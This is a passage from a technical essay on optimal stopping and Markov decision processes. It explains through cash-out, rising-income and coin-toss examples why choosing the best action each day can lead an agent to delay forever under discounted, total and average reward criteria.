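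A fixed daily charge would have a different effect. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) uses such a charge in a model of an animal or robot choosing between a target of known value and one of uncertain value. The agent can delay to take more measurements of the uncertain target, at a fixed charge per unit of time. Each measurement helps less than the one before, so after some point further measurements can't justify the delay. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and the charge for waiting for one measurement is 0.01 more than the most the agent could spend on reaching its chosen target, this point comes after 40 measurements.

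In the cash-out problem, an agent charged 0.01 a day stops on day 6 under the bounded rule. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the same date, because the payment by then is close to 1 and discounting reduces it by about 0.01 a day. Under the linear rule, the agent gains 1 and pays 0.01 for each day it waits, so it never stops. A discount factor does make it stop, because the loss from waiting another day grows with the payment.

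Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, analyse a noisy version of the linear rule. A drug company pays to enter a trial, and the regulator promises it a reward that depends on the evidence the trial produces. In one version of the contract, the company collects the reward once, when it ends the trial, and receives nothing if it never ends it. A reward R collected in round t is worth δ^t · log R to the company, where δ is its discount factor. Each round multiplies the evidence by a random factor, so log R changes by a random step that averages μ if the trial is going well.

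Chugg and colleagues' approximate rule is to collect as soon as log R reaches μ/log(1/δ). With δ = 0.99, this target equals 99.5 average steps, which falls between the two best dates under the linear rule. Since progress is random, the rule sets a target for the reward instead of a date, and a lucky company collects sooner. They also give a more exact target, which requires the company to know more about the distribution of its results. If no round can raise log R by more than a tenth of that target, the company gets at least 99.5 per cent of the best possible expected value.

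This result depends on the logarithm. The reward grows exponentially on average, so a company that valued the money itself rather than its logarithm might never want to collect it.

### When growth outruns the discount

Under exponential discounting, cashing on day t has a discounted value of (γ(1+r))^t, so the effect of waiting depends on whether γ(1+r) is below, equal to or above 1. With r = 0.1, it equals 1 when the discount factor γ is 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

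If γ(1+r) is below 1, each day of waiting lowers the score, so the agent should cash at once.

If γ(1+r) equals 1, cashing on any date scores 1 and never cashing scores 0. An agent that applies the one-step test each day is therefore always indifferent between cashing and waiting. If it breaks ties by waiting, it takes a best action every day and never collects anything. Blackwell's argument fails here because the discounted value of the uncollected reward after T days of waiting is γ^T · (1+r)^T, which stays at 1 instead of shrinking.

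If γ(1+r) is above 1, every date is worse than the next and the supremum is infinite. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1, cashing on day 10 scores 2.35 and cashing on day 100 scores about 5,000. No date is best or even close to best, and an agent that repeats the test each morning never cashes. The reasoning in the LessWrong post would be correct here, because the growth and the expected loss are both proportional to the payment, and the owner faces the same problem every day on a larger scale.

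The same threshold applies to Koopmans's splurge. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, a planner who discounts each person's utility at less than 2 per cent a year still gains by postponing the splurge.

*Irreversible investment under predictable growth* (Lange and Teulings, 2021) compares growth with a discount rate in the development of vacant land. An investor may build once on a plot she owns, choosing when to build and how large a building. In the paper's example, an investor in Manhattan in the 1980s can put up six storeys or twenty. Current rents justify only the smaller building, but if they keep rising she will regret having built it, so she may do best to wait.

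Let A be the value of the finished building minus its construction cost, if the investor builds the best size for that moment. Lange and Teulings show that she should build only if A is growing no faster than the discount rate, which is the one-step test in continuous time. In their model, this condition holds exactly when the rent covers the interest on the construction cost from the first day. Faster expected growth makes the condition harder to meet because it raises the value of floor space, and so the size and cost of the best building, without raising today's rent.

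In their example, the discount rate is 6 per cent a year, long-run rent growth is 1 per cent and construction costs are 70 per cent of the building's value. If rents are growing more than about 3.45 percentage points faster than their long-run rate, the investor should not build, however high rents are. Total rent growth at this threshold is about 4.5 per cent, still below the discount rate. The threshold is this low because a later building can also be larger, so the value of the opportunity grows faster than rents.

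Lange and Teulings write that it is then "never optimal to invest", but this holds only while the boom lasts. They assume that the excess growth fades by about 15 per cent a year. If rents start out growing 10 percentage points faster than their long-run rate, the investor waits about seven years. The wait would be endless only if rents grew fast in the long run. With these figures, the value of the opportunity eventually grows at 3.3 times the rate of rents, so if long-run rent growth were above 1.8 per cent a year, the value would keep growing faster than the 6 per cent discount rate and no date would be best. Lange and Teulings exclude this case by assumption.

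The result also depends on the investor being able to choose the building's size. If only one size is possible, she should build once rents are high enough to cover the interest on its cost, even in a boom. Adding random changes in rents to the model lowers the growth threshold, which makes waiting more attractive. The model is one explanation of why valuable land near fast-growing cities stays vacant for long periods; other economists attribute this to regulation. Lange and Teulings propose an empirical test of the model, but their argument for it is theoretical.

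### More patience, later dates

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the score of cashing on day t by 1.1^t, which favours later dates. So if an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers day 9 to every earlier date, an agent with γ = 0.99 does too, and it may prefer a still later date.

Kenneth Arrow and David Levhari proved in 1969 that more patient agents stop later when all payoffs are known in advance. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, extended this to random payoffs, which the agent may receive both while it continues and when it stops. They call one agent more patient than another if the ratio of its discount weight on a payoff to the other's rises with the delay. For constant discount factors, this means a larger γ. Their theorem says that the more patient agent stops at the same time or later, however the random payoffs turn out,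 provided that the agent can stop at any time and the final payment is nonnegative and bounded.

The freedom to stop at any time matters. A later version of the work, *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013), describes a project that earns money for a year, loses money for a year and then earns money again. If the agent could stop only at the start or after two years, a patient agent might refuse the project while an impatient one accepted it, because the impatient agent gives less weight to the second-year losses. An agent that could stop at any time would never choose either of those dates.

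The final payment must not be negative because patience has the opposite effect on unpleasant tasks. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a chore that gets worse the longer one puts it off. If it gets 5 per cent worse each year, someone who discounts at 3 per cent a year should do it at once, while someone who discounts at 7 per cent should leave it until the last day. Without a deadline, the person who discounts at 7 per cent would put it off forever.

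The theorem also applies to the rising-income problem. A larger γ makes every income more valuable, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same at every level, so it cancels when the agent compares levels. This leaves a cash-out problem with payments of n/(n+1).

As γ approaches 1, the best date moves further and further away in each problem:

| γ | Linear rule: best day | Bounded rule: best day | Rising income: best level |
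|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 or 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 or 100 | 6 | 9 or 10 |
| 0.999 | 999 or 1,000 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 or 10,000 | 13 | 99 or 100 |

Reducing 1 − γ by a factor of 100 multiplies the best date by about 100 under the linear rule, adds six or seven days to it under the bounded rule, and multiplies the best level by about 10 in the rising-income problem. The values in every column grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal, meaning best for every γ close enough to 1. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* notes that such a policy need not exist when there are infinitely many states.

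For any given day, the best policy waits on that day once γ is close enough to 1, so the day-by-day limit of the best policies as γ approaches 1 is to wait every day. Chakravarty's savings plans behaved the same way when he moved the final date later.

Hordijk studied such limits in general and gave conditions under which they are optimal for average reward. One condition is that, under every stationary policy, the long-run shares of time spent in each state add up to 1. An agent that never acts visits each day or level only once, so its shares are all 0 and Hordijk's theorem does not apply.

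Under the bounded rule, the best policy scores 0.638 at γ = 0.9, 0.927 at 0.99, 0.989 at 0.999 and 0.9986 at 0.9999. These scores approach 1, the supremum of the undiscounted payments, but the best policies converge to a policy that scores 0 at every discount factor.

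## Total reward, from 1965: why the best action each day can add up to nothing

In both waiting problems, the best date to act gets later without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. When the factor is exactly 1, the agent scores a policy by its total reward, the sum of everything it expects to collect. The theory for this case comes from two works of the mid-1960s.

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who has a choice of gambles at each fortune. In *Randomized Strategies and Terminal Distributions*, Maitra and Sudderth describe a strategy as a sequence of gambles that the gambler selects one at a time from those available. Blackwell's "Positive Dynamic Programming", presented in Berkeley in 1965 and published in 1967, deals with undiscounted problems in which no reward is negative, so the total reward always exists, though it may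 be infinite.

The cash-out problem fits both frameworks. The day corresponds to the gambler's fortune, and the two gambles are a guaranteed payment and a guaranteed move to the next day.

### The Bellman equation without a discount

Let V(t) be the supremum of what the agent can collect from day t on, if it has not yet cashed. Cashing brings g(t) and nothing more. Waiting brings 0 today and leaves V(t+1). The Bellman equation is therefore

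V(t) = max{ g(t), V(t+1) }

Under the bounded rule, V(t) = 1 on every day, because the agent can get a payment as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough. The equation holds, since the larger of 1 − 2^(−t) and 1 is 1. Waiting achieves this maximum every day, while cashing falls short by 2^(−t). An agent that always takes the maximizing action therefore waits forever and collects nothing.

The agent has the right value for V, so better estimates would not help it. But any constant of 1 or more also satisfies the equation. For example, V(t) = 5 works because the larger of 1 − 2^(−t) and 5 is 5. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution. Blackwell showed that without discounting, the true value is the smallest nonnegative solution. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024), a commentary on Blackwell's paper of the same name, recounts this result.

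Blackwell also gave a way to compute the value. The method starts by guessing that every day is worth 0, then applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. After one round the value of day t is g(t), after two it is g(t+1), and after n it is g(t+n−1), which is the most an agent can collect with n days left. These numbers rise to 1, the correct value. But in every round after the first, the maximizing action is to wait, so an agent that plans two or more days ahead and replans every morning never cashes.

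### Conserving and equalizing

Dubins and Savage's condition for a strategy to be optimal has two parts, and an agent that always takes the maximizing action meets only one of them. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated the result in standard probability theory and added conditions for epsilon-optimality, which Dubins and Savage had not considered. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, applied it to Markov decision processes and called the two parts "conserving" and "equalizing".

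A policy is conserving if every action it takes attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. It is equalizing if the expected value of the state it has reached shrinks to zero as the days pass. *Thirfty* [sic] *and equalizing policies* (2023), a set of lecture notes, uses Dubins and Savage's word "thrifty" for conserving. It says that a thrifty policy makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes", while an equalizing one ends up in states from which the agent can expect little further reward.

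To see how the two conditions work, add up what the agent has collected and the value of the state it is now in. Here is that sum for three policies under the bounded rule:

| Policy | Collected by the end of day 5 | Value still available | Collected by the end of day 10 | Value still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on day 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cash on day 10 | 0 | 1 | 1023/1024 | 0 |
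| Never cash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cashing on day 10 is equalizing because nothing remains to be collected afterwards, but it is not conserving because cashing lowers the sum by 1/1024. Never cashing is conserving because the sum stays at 1 forever, but it is not equalizing because the whole sum remains value still available. No policy in this problem is both, because waiting is the only action that conserves the value, and an agent that only waits never collects it.

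A policy is optimal exactly when it is conserving and equalizing. The proof needs nonnegative rewards and a finite value, and it starts from the inequality

V(start) ≥ expected rewards over the first n days + expected value of the state after n days

The right-hand side cannot exceed V(start), because V(start) already reflects the best possible play. It equals V(start) for every n if the policy is conserving, and falls below it once the policy takes an action that is not conserving. As n grows, the expected rewards approach the policy's total reward. If a conserving policy is also equalizing, the last term tends to zero, so the total reward equals V(start) and the policy is optimal.

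Conversely, suppose that a policy's total reward equals V(start). In the limit, the rewards alone then equal the left-hand side. The last term must therefore tend to zero, so the policy is equalizing, and the loss on every day must be zero, so the policy is also conserving.

The argument also explains why the daily test is enough under discounting. Discounting multiplies the last term by γ^n, which sends it to zero if the values are bounded, so every conserving policy is equalizing. Without discounting, the agent has to check separately that it will eventually collect the reward.

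Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that the result "holds in great generality" and that, in many economic models, its two conditions are equivalent to an Euler equation and a transversality condition. A plan satisfies the Euler equation if no small shift of consumption between neighbouring dates would improve it. It satisfies the transversality condition if the value of the unspent capital tends to zero over time. A savings plan that accumulates capital for ever can satisfy the Euler equation but not the transversality condition, so it can be a poor plan even though no small shift between neighbouring dates would improve it.

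### Endless delay with three states

The two waiting problems have infinitely many states, but Hordijk gives an example of the same trap with only three. The problem ends with a reward of 1 in state 2 and a reward of 2 in state 3. In state 1 the agent receives nothing and chooses two probabilities, a of moving to state 2 and b of moving to state 3. If it moves to neither, it stays in state 1 and chooses again the next day. It must choose b ≤ √a, so it cannot have a chance of the larger reward without also accepting some chance of the smaller one.

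With a = 1/100 and b = 1/10, the agent leaves on about one day in nine and collects 1.91 on average. With a = 1/10,000 and b = 1/100, it leaves on about one day in a hundred and collects 1.99. The smaller the probabilities, the larger b can be compared with a, so the supremum is 2. The agent could receive exactly 2 only if a were 0, but then b must also be 0, so the agent never leaves state 1 and earns nothing. Staying is nevertheless the only conserving choice.

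This cannot happen if there are finitely many states and finitely many actions in each. Hordijk proves that some stationary policy is then optimal, provided the total of absolute rewards is finite under every policy.

### Policies that come close

A problem with no optimal policy may still have nearly optimal ones. Under the bounded rule, a stationary policy can wait before day N and cash on day N or any later day. With N = 20, it comes within a millionth of the value from every starting day, since an agent that starts after day 20 collects even more. The policy "cash on day 20 and otherwise wait" does worse, because an agent that starts on day 21 would wait for ever.

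Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, considered problems with countably many states, no negative rewards and a finite value in every state. He proved that for any ε > 0, a single stationary policy collects at least a fraction 1 − ε of the value from every state.

Ornstein's guarantee is a proportion because Blackwell had already shown that a fixed margin is too much to ask. In Blackwell's example, the agent climbs through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level n it can take 2^n − 1 dollars, or toss a fair coin. Heads moves it up a level, and tails ends the game with nothing. (Blackwell pays out the money at a dollar a day, so the daily rewards are bounded even though the totals are not.) An agent that starts at level n, plans to toss k times and then takes the money expects

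(2^(n+k) − 1) / 2^k = 2^n − 2^(−k)

Starting from level 1, tossing zero, one, two or three times before taking the money gives an expected reward of 1, 1.5, 1.75 or 1.875. The value of level n is 2^n, but no policy attains it. Taking the money at any level gives 1 less than that level's value. Tossing is the only action that keeps the expected value at 2^n, so an agent that always chooses such an action tosses until it loses.

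A stationary policy either tosses at every level and collects nothing, or takes the money at some level and falls 1 dollar short of the value there. So no stationary policy is within half a dollar of the value at every level. A policy that remembers where the agent started can toss ten times and then take the money, which comes within 1/1024 of a dollar of the value from every starting level. A stationary policy can still come close in proportional terms, since one that takes the money from level 10 on collects at least 1023/1024 of the value from every level.

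The same distinction matters to an agent that tries to avoid the trap by accepting slightly imperfect actions. Hordijk proved that an agent can come as close to the value as it likes using only actions that lose at most a fixed small fraction of the value. If it tolerates losing a fixed amount instead, it may never collect. In Blackwell's game, an agent that tolerated a loss of 90 cents at each step would still have to toss every time, because taking the money always loses a dollar. Under the bounded rule, the value is 1 everywhere, so the two kinds of tolerance are the same. An agent that tolerates a loss of 1/1000 may cash from day 10 on, but it may also keep waiting, since waiting loses nothing. The tolerance therefore helps only if the agent prefers to collect when both actions are allowed.

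If rewards can be negative, stationary policies can do much worse. Peerzada describes an example of Ornstein's in which an agent shuttles between two states and chooses a whole number n on each round. With probability 1/n, it then loses a dollar and the game ends. An agent that chooses the same n every time is certain to lose the dollar eventually. One that starts with n = 1,000 and doubles it on every round has a probability below 0.2 per cent of ever losing it. This second agent will probably put off the loss for ever, but to do so it has to remember how many rounds have passed.

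In a large class of problems, then, the agent can come close to the value without memory. If some policy attains the value, a stationary policy, which needs no memory, does too, according to the abstract of a 1970 paper by Blackwell, reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica. Hordijk's proof combines Ornstein's theorem with the two conditions. For nonnegative rewards, it runs as follows.

Suppose an optimal policy exists, and remove every action that is not conserving. The optimal policy uses none of the removed actions, so the values stay the same. By Ornstein's theorem, some stationary policy that uses only the remaining actions collects at least half of the value from every state. After n days, the value of the state the agent has reached is then at most twice the reward this policy has yet to collect. That remaining reward shrinks to zero as n grows, because the policy's total reward is finite.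 The policy is therefore equalizing as well as conserving, so it collects the full value.

The argument relies on its premise when we remove every action that is not conserving. Under the bounded rule, the agent can then only wait, and the value drops from 1 to 0.

Ornstein constructed a problem with uncountably many states in which a gambler can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as he likes from every state, yet every stationary strategy has some starting state from which its chance is below one half. Orkin's *On Stationary Policies* (1974) and Frid's *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming* (1970) showed that one can avoid this failure by fixing a probability distribution over starting states and ignoring a set of probability zero. Dubins and Sudderth's *On the Adequacy of Stationary Plans for Gambling Problems* (1977) still listed as open whether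 stationary strategies are good enough from every state in a broad class of problems where the gambler may stop at any time. These difficulties don't affect the two waiting problems, which have countably many states.

### Drawing the date at random

Under the linear rule no fixed date comes close to the infinite supremum, but a random date can attain it.

Suppose that the agent waits on day 0 and, on each later day n, cashes with probability 1/(n+1) if it hasn't already done so. The probability that it is still waiting after day n is

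1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

The probability that the agent is still waiting after day n is 1/(n+1), which shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually cashes in with probability 1. The probability that it cashes in on day n is 1/n − 1/(n+1) = 1/(n(n+1)). Multiplying by the payment n gives 1/(n+1), so the expected reward is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. The policy therefore attains the supremum and is optimal under total reward.

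Although this policy is optimal under total reward, half the time the agent cashes on day 1 and receives 1, and 99 times out of 100 it receives no more than 99. Cashing one day later would always bring 1 more, but the expected reward would still be infinite, so total reward ranks the two policies equally. Overtaking reward ranks the later policy higher because its expected running total ends up ahead by an amount that approaches 1.

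An agent that reconsiders each morning would not carry out the policy either. Suppose the draw on day 40 comes up "cash". The agent can take 40 now, or ignore the draw and follow the same rule from tomorrow, which has an infinite expected reward. It would ignore the draw every time. Choosing the date in advance doesn't help. Maitra and Sudderth prove that randomizing at each stage is equivalent to choosing a whole strategy at random at the start, so the agent could draw its cashing date then, picking day n with probability 1/(n(n+1)). But when that day came, drawing a new date would look better than cashing. The policy is optimal only for an agent that binds itself to the result of the draw.

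Cashing on day 40 is not a conserving action, because it yields 40 and the optimal value is infinite, yet the optimal policy cashes. This doesn't contradict the theorem about conserving and equalizing policies, which assumes finite values. Hordijk notes that in his setting, if every policy, including every randomized one, has a finite expected total of absolute rewards, then the supremum of these totals is also finite.

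Under the exponential rule, the agent can cash with the same probability every day and still have an infinite expected reward. With r = 0.1, that probability can be 1/11. The agent is then still waiting on day t with probability (10/11)^t, and the payment that day is (11/10)^t. These multiply to 1, so each day adds 1/11 to the expected reward and the sum is infinite, though the agent waits only ten days on average.

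Randomizing does not help under the bounded rule. The agent's score is the average of the payments, weighted by the probability of cashing on each date, and since every payment is below 1, so is the average. The policy that was optimal under the linear rule scores about 0.69 here, less than the 0.75 from cashing on day 2 for certain. Randomizing can reach an infinite supremum, because ever larger payments can raise the average without limit even when each is unlikely, but it cannot reach a finite supremum that no single payment reaches.

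### Incomes that all add up to infinity

In the rising-income problem, accepting at level 1 brings 1/2 a day forever, and accepting at level 99 brings 0.99 a day forever after 98 days of nothing. The total is infinite whichever level is accepted, so all levels tie for best. Only never accepting, with a total of 0, does worse.

Total reward can assign the same value to policies that almost everyone would rank differently. An agent that accepts at level 1 with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise climbs for ever, has an infinite expected total, the same as an agent that accepts at level 1 for certain.

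The Bellman equation doesn't determine which action to take either. The value of every level is infinite, so accepting and moving up both attain the maximum at every level. An agent that always breaks the tie by moving up takes a maximizing action every day and ends with 0. Hordijk's theory excludes such problems because it requires finite totals. Average reward does distinguish the levels, but under it, too, an agent can climb for ever while choosing a maximizing action each day.

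### Triple or nothing

In each of these cases the agent collects nothing because it never stops waiting. A gamble can have the same effect even though it is sure to end. An agent starts with 1 and, before each toss of a fair coin, may stop and keep what it has. Heads triples its money, and tails loses it all. If the agent plans to toss k times and then stop, it expects

(1/2)^k × 3^k = 1.5^k

Each further toss raises the expected reward by half. After ten tosses the agent expects 57.7, because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049. After twenty it expects 3,325, because it has about a one in a million chance of holding 3.5 billion. An agent that compares tossing with stopping will always toss, so it will eventually lose everything, on average on the second toss.

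Choosing how many times to toss gives the same expected rewards as choosing a date in the cash-out problem with the exponential rule and r = 0.5. A random stopping rule can have an infinite expected reward here too. If the agent stops with probability 1/3 before each toss, it stops with 3^k in hand with probability (1/3)^(k+1), so each k adds 1/3 to the expected reward. This agent has a probability of 1/2 of ending with more than zero.

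In the cash-out problem under the bounded rule, an agent that waits for ever always has the same value left to collect. In the coin games, the probability that the game is still going shrinks to zero, but the amount at stake grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks. In Blackwell's game, an agent that starts at level 1 has a chance of 2^(−k) of still playing after k tosses, and it would then be at a level worth 2^(k+1). The expected value is 2 after any number of tosses, so tossing for ever is not equalizing. An agent that is certain to reach the end of a problem can therefore still fail to collect its value if the values it passes through have no upper limit.

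### Models in which the agent must stop

Some undiscounted models avoid this problem by giving endless delay an infinite cost. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis study an agent that moves through a finite network towards a destination. At each node it chooses among probability distributions over the next node and incurs a cost, which may be positive or negative. Its aim is to reach the destination at the lowest expected total cost. They call a stationary policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every node. They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper one has an infinite cost from some starting node.

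The assumption is natural in the problem that started this line of work. In 1962, J. H. Eaton and Lotfi Zadeh asked how to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. A pursuer that never catches the target takes infinite time, so a policy that never finishes is automatically the worst.

Under this assumption, and a technical condition that ensures a best action exists at each node, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Any stationary policy that attains the minimum in the equation is optimal, so there is no need to check separately that the agent will finish. This is because, under such a policy, the expected cost so far plus the expected value of the current node always equals the value of the starting node, which is finite. If the policy were improper, the expected cost from some node would grow without limit, and the sum could not stay finite.

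Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that this does not cover stopping problems in which the agent incurs a cost or receives a reward only when it stops. Never stopping then gives a total of 0, which is worse than the best policy but not infinitely bad. They show what goes wrong with a small loop. Restated in terms of rewards, the agent can take a reward of 1, which never grows, or go round the loop and face the same choice again. Any value of 1 or more solves the Bellman equation, as in the cash-out problem, and an agent that believed the value was 5 would go round the loop for ever.

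In another of their examples, an agent chooses a number u each day, greater than 0 and at most 1. It receives u that day and leaves with probability u. With any fixed u, it eventually leaves and collects 1 on average. Every choice of u attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, since u + (1 − u) × 1 = 1. But if the agent starts with u = 1/2 and halves it every day, it has a 29 per cent chance of never leaving and collects only 0.71 on average. Every stationary policy in this problem is proper, but choosing an action that attains the maximum each day can still produce a policy that isn't.

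Forbidding policies that may go on forever removes the never-acting policy from the cash-out problem and little else. Under the bounded rule, the supremum is still 1, no date attains it, and waiting is still the only conserving action each day. The agent must now violate the Bellman equation by cashing out on some day, but the ban doesn't determine which day.

A cost for each day of waiting does more, because it changes which action looks best in the daily comparison. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (Peng, Stachurski and Yang, 2026) analyses undiscounted stopping problems with possibly infinitely many states, where the agent incurs a nonnegative, bounded cost for each day it continues and another when it exits. The agent has no reason to continue once exiting costs no more than one further day, so the first time this happens is the latest it needs to stop. If that time arrives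 with probability 1 and the expected cost of continuing until then is bounded, the Bellman equation has a unique solution and an optimal policy exists.

The bounded rule fits this framework if the exit cost is what the agent gives up by cashing, which is 2^(−t). If waiting is free, the exit cost never falls to the cost of another day, so the theorem doesn't apply. With a charge of 0.01 a day, the exit cost drops below the charge on day 7, since 1/128 is less than 1/100, and no policy worth considering waits beyond that. In the proof, the value still unsettled after n days is at most a fixed bound times the probability that the agent has not stopped. The assumption must supply both the bound and the certainty of stopping for this product to go to zero. The bounded cash-out problem without a charge doesn't guarantee stopping, and the coin games have no bound.

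Peng and colleagues apply their theorem to a statistical problem that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. An observer must decide which of two probability distributions is generating the data, and pays for each new observation and for a wrong decision. As evidence accumulates, a mistake eventually becomes so unlikely that another observation costs more than it could save. The theorem requires only that the two distributions differ.

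The linear rule falls outside it because its payments are unbounded. A daily charge makes never cashing infinitely costly, as the shortest-path assumption requires. But if the charge is less than 1 a day, the agent still gains by waiting each further day, so it never stops and its losses grow without limit.

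## Average reward, 1957 to the present: indifferent to one payoff, out of reach for an income

Total reward gives every level of the rising-income problem the same infinite score. Average reward divides the running total by the number of days, which keeps the score finite and ranks an income of 0.99 a day above one of 0.5. But a payoff the agent collects only once does not affect the score.

### Games that never stop and machines that wear out

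The average-reward criterion entered the field from game theory. In *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities* (1957), Dean Gillette studied two players whose moves take them from state to state in a game that never ends. Their winnings can add up to infinity, so he scored them by their average per round. Derman credits Gillette and a 1962 paper of his own with the basic theorem for a single decision maker, which says that with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy has the best average.

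Operations researchers adopted average reward because many of the systems they managed had no set end date. *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (Howard, 1964) lists maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control as applications of its models. A firm that restocks a warehouse every week faces much the same choice each time, and its first month's earnings soon have little effect on its average. Using the average also means the firm doesn't have to choose a discount factor.

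Howard had met a problem of this kind in confidential work on the catalogue business of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. As Howard (2002) recalled, the best policy was expected to raise the catalogue's profits by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. The calculation used value iteration, which finds the best plan for one period, then two, then three and so on. Howard suspected that he could find the best policy directly, and after about six months he had a method for doing so, policy iteration. Because the Sears work was secret, Howard (1960) left it out of the book that introduced the method and used the problems of a toymaker in the opening chapters instead.

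Ross explains the average-reward criterion in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, a 1967 Stanford report that became a 1968 article, with a machine that deteriorates until its owner replaces it. Suppose a new machine earns 10 on its first day, 8 on its second, 6 on its third and 4 on its fourth, and that replacing it takes a day and costs 2. An owner who replaces it after one day of work averages 4 a day. Replacing it after two days gives 5.33, after three days 5.5 and after four days 5.2, so the owner should replace it after three.

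The Bellman equation for average reward is

g + v(s) = max over actions { reward today + expected v(next state) }

Here g is the best average and v(s) is the relative value of state s, the lasting advantage an agent gets from being there. With g = 5.5 and the value of a new machine set to 0, machines that have worked for one, two and three days have relative values of −4.5, −7 and −7.5. Policy iteration solves the equation for some initial policy, switches actions wherever another action makes the right-hand side larger, and repeats. If the owner starts by replacing the machine after every day of work, one round gives the three-day rule.

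### A single payment averages to nothing

Under the linear rule, an agent that cashes on day 99 has averaged 0.99 a day after 100 days, 0.0099 after 10,000 days and 0 in the limit. Every other date also averages 0 in the limit, as does never cashing, so never cashing is optimal, tied with every fixed date. An agent that applies the criterion each morning is always indifferent between cashing and waiting, so whether it ever cashes depends on how it breaks ties. *Denumerable controlled Markov chains with strong average optimality criterion* describes the average as "rather underselective" because it ignores what happens over any finite stretch of time.

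The result would change if the problem had a last day. Under the linear rule, waiting until that day to cash would give an average reward close to 1, however distant the day.

Randomizing when to cash does not raise the expected average above 0 under the linear rule. A payment on day t adds t/T to the average over T days, which is close to 0 unless t is a large fraction of T, and the chance of cashing that late shrinks to zero as T grows. Payments under the bounded rule add even less. Under the exponential rule, the payment can grow faster than the chance of still waiting for it shrinks. With r = 0.1, cashing with probability 1/11 each day gives an infinite expected total and an expected average of 1/11. If the agent instead picks day n with probability 1/(n(n+1)), its expected average is infinite. In every run, the agent still collects one payment followed by zeros, so its long-run average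 is 0. Never cashing is optimal under the exponential rule only if one rules out such policies or computes each run's long-run average before taking the expected value.

### An income of 1 that no policy reaches

In the rising-income problem the unpaid days of climbing fade from the average, and an agent that accepts at level n averages n/(n+1).

| Policy | Average after 100 days | Average after 10,000 days | Long-run average |
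|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at level 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accept at level 9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accept at level 99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Accept at level 999 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Never accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supremum is 1, and no policy attains it, randomized or not. Derman argued that if there is any chance that the agent accepts at some level, it may receive that level's income for ever, which pulls its expected average below 1. If there is no such chance, it climbs for ever and averages 0. A policy that climbs until it reaches level 99 or higher and then accepts comes within 0.01 of the supremum from every starting level.

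Under average reward, the days spent climbing before accepting don't affect the long-run average, so accepting at level n is worth the same as a single payment of n/(n+1) under total reward. The rising-income problem therefore becomes a cash-out problem with bounded payments and has the same difficulty. From any level, the agent can still obtain an average as close to 1 as it likes. Moving up preserves that prospect, while accepting reduces it to n/(n+1), so moving up is the only conserving action at every level, and an agent that takes it each day never accepts.

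Discounting gives good policies here. At a discount factor of 0.99 the agent accepts at level 9 or 10 and averages 0.90 or 0.91, and at 0.9999 it averages 0.99. Ross constructed a problem in which discounting fails. An agent earns 1 for each day that it works. If it retires after n days, it receives 2 a day for the next n days and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to retire after 138 days, which earns a discounted total of 112.5, compared with 100 for working for ever. But retiring on any date gives an average reward of 0, compared with 1 for working for ever. The best discounted policy retires at some point however close the factor is to 1, so it always averages 0.

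Ross proved that policies optimal for discounted reward come close to the best average reward if, as the discount factor approaches 1, no state's discounted value falls below the starting state's by more than some fixed amount. For an agent whose pension has run out, the shortfall is 112.5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 11,250 at 0.9999, so the result does not apply.

### Collecting before moving on

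The rising-income problem has no best policy because accepting is final. Suppose instead that the agent can choose again each day. At level n, it can collect 1 − 1/n and stay there, or receive 0 and move to level n+1. This variant is in the IISc slides, and Ross gave it in terms of costs.

If the agent collects n times at each level n and then moves up, it finishes level N after N(N+3)/2 days with a total of N(N−1)/2, an average of

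(N − 1)/(N + 3)

The average reward is 0.69 after ten levels, 0.96 after a hundred and 0.996 after a thousand. The long-run average is 1, so the policy is optimal. The average keeps rising because each stay is longer than the last, so the unpaid days of climbing become a smaller share of the total.

No deterministic stationary policy can average 1. Such a policy either stays at some level n forever and averages 1 − 1/n, or moves up every day and averages 0.

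A stationary policy can use randomness instead of counting. At level n, the agent moves up with probability 1/n each day and otherwise collects, so its expected reward that day is (1 − 1/n)², which is 0.81 at level 10 and 0.98 at level 100. The agent eventually leaves every level, so the chance that it is still below any given level shrinks to zero. Its expected reward on day t therefore approaches 1 as t grows, and so does its average reward.

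Comparing the two actions each day does not help find either policy. An agent that stays today can still move up tomorrow, so both actions preserve a prospective average of 1 at every level. Every policy is therefore conserving, even staying at level 1 forever, which has an average reward of 0.

### From no best policy to a best policy with a calendar

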